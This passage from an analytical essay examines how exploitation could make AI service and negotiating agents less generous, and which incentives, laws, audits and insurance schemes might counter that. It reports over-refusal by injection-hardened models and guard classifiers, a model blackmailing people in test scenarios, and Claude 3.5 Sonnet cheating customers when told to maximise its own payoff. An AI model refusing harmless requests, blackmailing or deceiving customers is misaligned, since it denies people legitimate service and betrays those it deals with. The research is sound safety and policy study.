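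Over-defence also isn't inevitable. Meta's own version of SecAlign, built on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, took a valid first step in 95% of tasks. Li and Zhao report that it refused only 0.2% of harmless texts. That figure must come from a set larger than 61 texts, since one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%.

More recent methods aim to avoid over-defence. *RAISED* (2026) found that two standard kinds of defence training noticeably changed a model's answers to 500 harmless questions, while training it on outputs close to its own kept the answers nearly the same. *SecPO* (2026) reports strong resistance to injections while losing little performance on nine benchmarks of harmless tasks. These results suggest that over-defence is more likely a fault in particular training methods than an unavoidable result of guarding an agent.

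A deployer can also leave the agent's training alone and put a separate guard model in front of it to screen incoming text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several such guards on harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks, and the guards wrongly flagged between 0% and 10.6% of the prompts. An honest customer blocked by the guard is no better off than one refused by the agent. But the agent doesn't learn anything from the guard's decision, so it treats everyone else as before.

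### Is there a common setting for trust?

Distrust of one group could spread easily if a model used the same internal mechanism to decide how far to trust anyone. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in six open models. They used 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies. One reply relied on a user's claim that the assistant couldn't check, and the other completed the task without relying on it. They learned a pattern from these pairs that they could add to a model's internal activity to make the model more or less trusting.

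The pattern came entirely from conversations with users, but it also affected how much agents trusted text returned by their tools. When the researchers used it to lower trust in both users and tool text, the success rate of prompt injections against Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34% to 7%. A moderate reduction in trust had little effect on harmless tasks for most models, but a larger reduction made some models too cautious.

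Because of this shared pattern, distrust could spread from one source to another. But when Lasnier and colleagues lowered the agent's trust in only the user's messages, it still trusted tool outputs, and injections succeeded as often as before. They adjusted the models' activity directly, so the study doesn't show whether training against exploiters would lower trust in every source or only in the exploiters.

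### From one game to another

Economic games would be a good way to test this, because a new game can present the same kind of choice without the old cues. Researchers could train an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma against people who always defect, until it defects too, then have it play the Stag Hunt with cooperative people, where cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting. An agent that had learned only to protect its payoff would cooperate in the second game, while one that had learned to distrust people would defect and earn less.

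The second player's choice in the Trust game could then help tell distrust from ill will, as it did for people. If the agent takes all the points after its partner has cooperated, it has become less generous for some reason other than distrust.

Agents don't always seem to become distrustful after tough training. The grocery buyers trained for profit became slightly more trusting. But in the fishery, text about human motives was enough to change how a model treated other agents in a task that the text never mentioned.

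### What developers teach about suspicion

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models and is used in training them. Anthropic took the risk of poor generalisation into account when writing it. An earlier version listed separate principles. The current one gives reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants, because Anthropic thinks models must be able to apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules.

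The guidance takes the same approach to suspicion, which Claude may show towards another agent once it becomes clear that the agent is adversarial. Because this suspicion is a response to how a particular agent behaves, it does not justify assuming bad intent in everyone else. A rule such as "refuse any refund without a receipt" would be easier to check, but the agent would have to infer what the rule implies about customers.

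Anthropic has some evidence that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples. *Teaching Claude why* describes attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in test scenarios. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate assessment of the model's conduct. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve conduct in situations unlike the training. Anthropic's fuller account of the work adds that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct in these scenarios to zero, although the conversations involved no tools or autonomous work.

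The blackmail result complicates the comparison with insecure code, because the effects of narrow training on good conduct hardly spread at all, whereas those of narrow training on bad conduct spread widely. Training a refund agent on thousands of fraud cases might therefore not change how it treats other customers. The cue explanation predicts the same for requests that look nothing like fraud.

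But giving reasons may not remove every conflict. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that current training rewards a model both for trusting users, because it should be helpful, and for distrusting them, because it should be cautious. It claims that models therefore lean towards suspicion when a request is ambiguous. A service agent faces the same conflict whenever a customer asks for a refund without proof, because an honest request and a false one can be worded identically.

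## Which incentives could keep agents generous?

The argument that exploitation makes agents less generous depends on four premises. A remedy has to make only one of them false, but someone also needs a reason to adopt it.

### Rewarding the agent for the other side's gains

Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a developer can change what counts as a good score. Training therefore doesn't have to favor the behavior that loses less.

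Suppose an agent claims a share s of the surplus and the chance of a deal is 1 − s², so greedier claims fail more often. The developer rewards each deal with

s + w(1 − s),

where w is the weight on the counterpart's share. The average reward is then (1 − s²)(s + w(1 − s)), which is highest when

3(1 − w)s² + 2ws = 1 − w.

| Weight on the counterpart (w) | Best share to claim (s) | Chance of a deal | Deployer's average earnings | Counterpart's average earnings |
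|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When w is 1, every deal earns the agent the same reward however the two sides divide it, so the agent claims nothing to make sure they reach a deal.

A deployer that earns only its own share has no reason to choose a weight above zero, because its average earnings, s(1 − s²), are exactly what the agent maximises when w is 0. A weight of 0.5 lowers those earnings by 23%. A weight of 0.1 lowers them by only 0.6% and raises the counterpart's earnings by 15%, but even that small loss puts the deployer at a disadvantage if companies copy whichever agent earns most.

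Repeat business can make the agent with a weight of 0.5 more profitable than the selfish agent. If only counterparts who reach a deal return, and they return to both agents at the same rate, it earns more over time once that rate passes 61%. A rule could have the same effect if it made the selfish agent's conduct cost it at least 9% of the surplus per negotiation.

The profit-trained negotiators described earlier all had a weight of zero, so they don't show what a positive weight would do. The closest evidence comes from Erlei's market for expert services, where Erlei changed a model's instructions but not its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently cheated its customers when it was told to maximise its own payoff or given no objective. Telling it to maximise the total payoff, or to care about fairness, generally made it honest, though not in every version of the market.

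A weighted reward also counts what an exploiter gains. In the earlier refund example, a shop that grants every $40 request loses money once more than a third are fraudulent. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would keep granting them until two thirds were fraudulent, and one with a weight of 1 would never refuse. The developer would need to apply the weight only to honest customers, which requires some way to identify them.

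### Making exploitation rare

Identity, reputation and verification all go after the premise that people exploit generous agents.

Persistent accounts let a shop treat customers according to their records. Suppose 40% of refund requests are fraudulent, and granting them all loses an average of $4 per request compared with refusing them all. Half the requests come from established accounts, where 10% are fraudulent, and half from new accounts, where 70% are. Granting only the requests from established accounts gains an average of $14 on each one granted, so the shop can be generous to those customers. But it still refuses every request from a new account, including the 30% that are honest.

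A customer's record deters fraud only if the customer wants to keep it. Suppose the shop catches one false claim in four, refuses it and closes the account. A fraudster gains $30 per attempt on average, before counting the loss of the account, so cheating is unprofitable only if the account is worth more than $120 to them. Someone who never plans to shop there again loses nothing when the account is closed. The agent also has to recognise returning customers, as the models of repeated dealings require.

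A reputation system shares these records between companies. It can deter people who never cheat the same shop twice, because the next shop's agent can check their record. But it also spreads mistakes, such as a false accusation against an honest customer. Robotaxi companies that shared records of drivers who cut in would have to identify people who never agreed to deal with them.

Verification can protect an agent and also make it more generous. In the refund example, if 10% of requests are fraudulent, a perfect check is worth up to $4 per request because it stops the fraudulent ones. If 40% are fraudulent, it is worth up to $12 because it lets the shop pay honest customers it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's shop got some of this benefit from procedures such as collecting payment before ordering.

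A purchasing agent can protect itself by refusing to deal with a supplier, but a robotaxi at a junction can't refuse to deal with other road users. Even where refusal is possible, Ao and Wu found that it ends selfish players' advantage in only some equilibria.

### Rewards and punishments for people

An agent could also respond to how each person behaves. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested this with nearly 2,000 people, who played 20 rounds of a common-pot game in groups of four. The game was like the one Mutzner and colleagues used. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines, so any difference between them and the other players must come from what people believed about their partners.

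Some groups could pay to reward other players after each round, some could pay to punish them, and some could do either.

| What players could see or do | How much less they contributed with supposed machines (tokens, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
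| Also reward or punish players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone both raised contributions, but people still contributed less with supposed machine partners than with human ones. When both tools were available, the researchers no longer detected this gap, although the data are still compatible with one of up to 2.3 tokens. Compared with groups that had only one tool, people with supposed machine partners contributed 1.8 tokens more, while people with human partners contributed 1 token less. This unwelcome decrease was not statistically significant, but it accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

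Makovi and colleagues offer an explanation they call exploratory. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to test how little they could give and still be rewarded. This tendency disappeared when punishment was also possible. Players used only about 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat seems to have mattered more than the punishments. If so, a generous agent might protect itself by being able to punish, even if it seldom does.

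A shop could try something similar by offering better terms to customers with honest records and closing the accounts of those who make false claims. However, the experiment didn't test rewards or punishments given by real machines, and customers might resent them more from a company's agent than from another player.

In an exploratory comparison, groups contributed as much when one or two of the partners were supposedly machines as when all were human. Mutzner and colleagues found much the same, and suggested this was because individual contributions were hidden. But people in the study in the table's first row also saw only totals, and they still gave less when all their partners were supposedly machines. The presence of other people who would lose money seems a better explanation. Companies might therefore also reduce exploitation by showing customers who loses money when an agent is exploited,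 although Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people exploited an agent in repeated games even though it acted for a human.

Passing the agent off as a human would avoid the machine penalty. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if knowing it might affect their decisions. The experiments on exploitation suggest that knowing would often affect them.

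### Making good conduct visible

If customers can recognise a fair agent and prefer it, a generous agent may no longer lose more than a less generous one. The best evidence comes from the part of Erlei's experiment in which experts could delegate to a language model. A customer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

The table shows what happened when no rules protected customers.

| Model's objective | Could customers see it? | Share of possible gains achieved | Customer's average earnings | Expert's average earnings |
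|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always self-interest | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always self-interest | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the objective, disclosure cut the share of customers who picked a self-interested model from 53% to 11%. The share who picked a model that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%, which shows that customers were willing to pay more (a top price of 8 rather than 5) for an adviser they had reason to trust.

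But experts earned the most, 1.9, when their models were self-interested and customers couldn't see it. Those customers earned less on average than if they hadn't gone to an expert. So experts have little reason to disclose their models' objectives voluntarily, and a selfish expert could claim to be fair. Erlei expects customers to dismiss such claims unless someone enforces them. When customers could at least check which treatment they had received, experts instead earned the most when they chose their models' objectives and customers could see them.

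The customers in this experiment had no way to cheat an expert, which limits what it can show about exploitation. Disclosing a fair objective attracted customers without attracting exploiters, but a shop that announced that its agent grants refunds on trust would attract both. Certifying that an agent is honest would be safer than certifying that it is generous. A buyer can't take a seller's money by knowing that the seller's agent never lies about costs, whereas Ao and Wu's selfish players profit because they can see that the other side's AI must cooperate.

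A useful certificate would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as the underlying model, and lapse when the company changes either. Otherwise a company could pass the test with one set of instructions and sell the agent with another.

Ao and Wu mention older devices that don't depend on inspecting anyone's software, including escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides deliver, and bonds that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. With the payoffs used throughout, an agent gains 2 by cheating a cooperator. If cheating is detected one time in five, the agent's owner must stake a bond of at least 10 for cheating to be unprofitable. That could favour large companies, which can afford to tie up more money.

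Law could also require disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and in July the FTC (2026) proposed a policy on how the ban applies to companies that market AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposal is based on the assumption that people expect an AI system to pursue their objective unless the company tells them otherwise. An adviser that secretly steered customers towards its owner's products could therefore be deceptive. The proposal seems less relevant to an agent that openly bargains for the other side, because nobody expects it to serve the customer.

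The policy was not yet in force when PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported on it. Public comments had closed on 31 July, and the FTC hadn't said when it might adopt a final version. PYMNTS also notes that the FTC has no test to tell an honest mistake from deliberate steering.

### Limiting what deception can earn

Penalties can also make some kinds of ungenerous conduct expensive, so that being less generous no longer means losing less. UK consumer law already does this for deception. Under the CMA guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The agent must not mislead customers through what it says or leaves out. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

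The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but it explains what the CMA expects when it enforces the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

How much this deters companies depends on their chance of getting caught. Suppose a company gains 2% of a year's turnover by letting its agent mislead customers. Even at the maximum fine, it would lose money on average only if the chance of being fined were above 20%. Compensation and bad publicity would lower that threshold, and smaller fines would raise it.

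Consumer law also limits some of the ways an agent can guard against exploitation. UK customers have legal rights to refunds, such as for faulty goods, and the CMA says businesses must not make these rights difficult to use. An agent that treated every claim as probable fraud could break the law even if it never lied.

Much hard bargaining is still legal, though, because an agent can hold out for a high price while telling the truth. Consumer law mostly doesn't cover negotiations between two businesses, so it would give little protection to a supplier that depends on Walmart's agent.

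The FTC has also proposed a limit on one profitable tactic, setting each customer's price from personal data such as browsing and past purchases. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that, under the proposal of 19 August, a business should clearly disclose personalised pricing where customers wouldn't expect it. The business could do this by saying that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Calling the price "specially selected" could be misleading. If the FTC adopts the policy, a company could still charge some people more, as long as it told them the price was personalised.

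Legal limits can also weaken. In the US, the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past cases and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta) cites the FTC's decision to set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, as an example of the new approach. The FTC still pursues deceptive claims about AI products, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also sees this distinction in the agency's recent policy.

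Erlei's results suggest that enforceable liability can do more than disclosure. When the rules obliged a self-interested model, acting as the expert, to solve each customer's problem, people and the model together achieved 84% of the possible gains, up from 37%. Once experts were liable, disclosing their objectives made no significant difference. But the experts kept most of the increase. In groups of four customers and four experts, the customers' total earnings rose from 3.6 to 7.6, while the experts' rose from 5.2 to 12.4. Liability guaranteed customers the right treatment but didn't guarantee a low price, and the experiment enforced it every time.

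### What audits can add

A company that looks only at profit may not notice that its agent has become dishonest. Audits measure conduct separately from profit, so the company or a regulator can reject an agent that earns more by misleading people. The CMA similarly advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review their agents' conversations and refund decisions.

An auditor could go further and send test customers, some honest and some not, to see whether any difference in how the agent treats them is justified. The tests would have to use the agent's real instructions and resemble its real work, since an agent can behave badly in only one setting. They would have to measure generosity as well as honesty, because an agent that never lies but refuses every refund it can would pass an audit for deception.

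### Pooling the losses

Insurance can shift the loss from exploitation away from whoever controls the agent's design. In the earlier example where 5% of customers were exploiters, a generous service agent made $7.50 per customer after losing $2 to exploitation, while a guarded one made $8.55.

Suppose every shop has to pay the same premium into a fund that covers losses to exploiters. The premium lowers both agents' earnings equally, so it doesn't affect which is more profitable. With its losses covered, the generous agent earns $9.50 before the premium, compared with the guarded agent's $8.55. If each shop bears 40% of its own losses, the generous agent still earns more, at $8.70, and the shop has some reason to catch fraudsters.

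Such a fund can fail in at least two ways. If the insurer raises the premium for shops that lose more, each shop again pays for its own losses and the guarded agent regains its advantage. If joining is voluntary, shops with guarded agents will stay out, because they would pay the premium and claim nothing. The fund then insures only generous shops, whose premiums must cover all their losses, so they earn $7.50 again.

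A marketplace could avoid the second problem by charging every seller the same fee and refunding part of what they lose to fraud. Because it would see claims across all its sellers, it could also catch people who cheat each one only once. But if this made the sellers' agents easy targets, more exploiters would arrive and the fee would have to rise. If sellers still bore 40% of their losses, the generous agent would lose its advantage once exploiters made up about 6% of customers instead of 5%.
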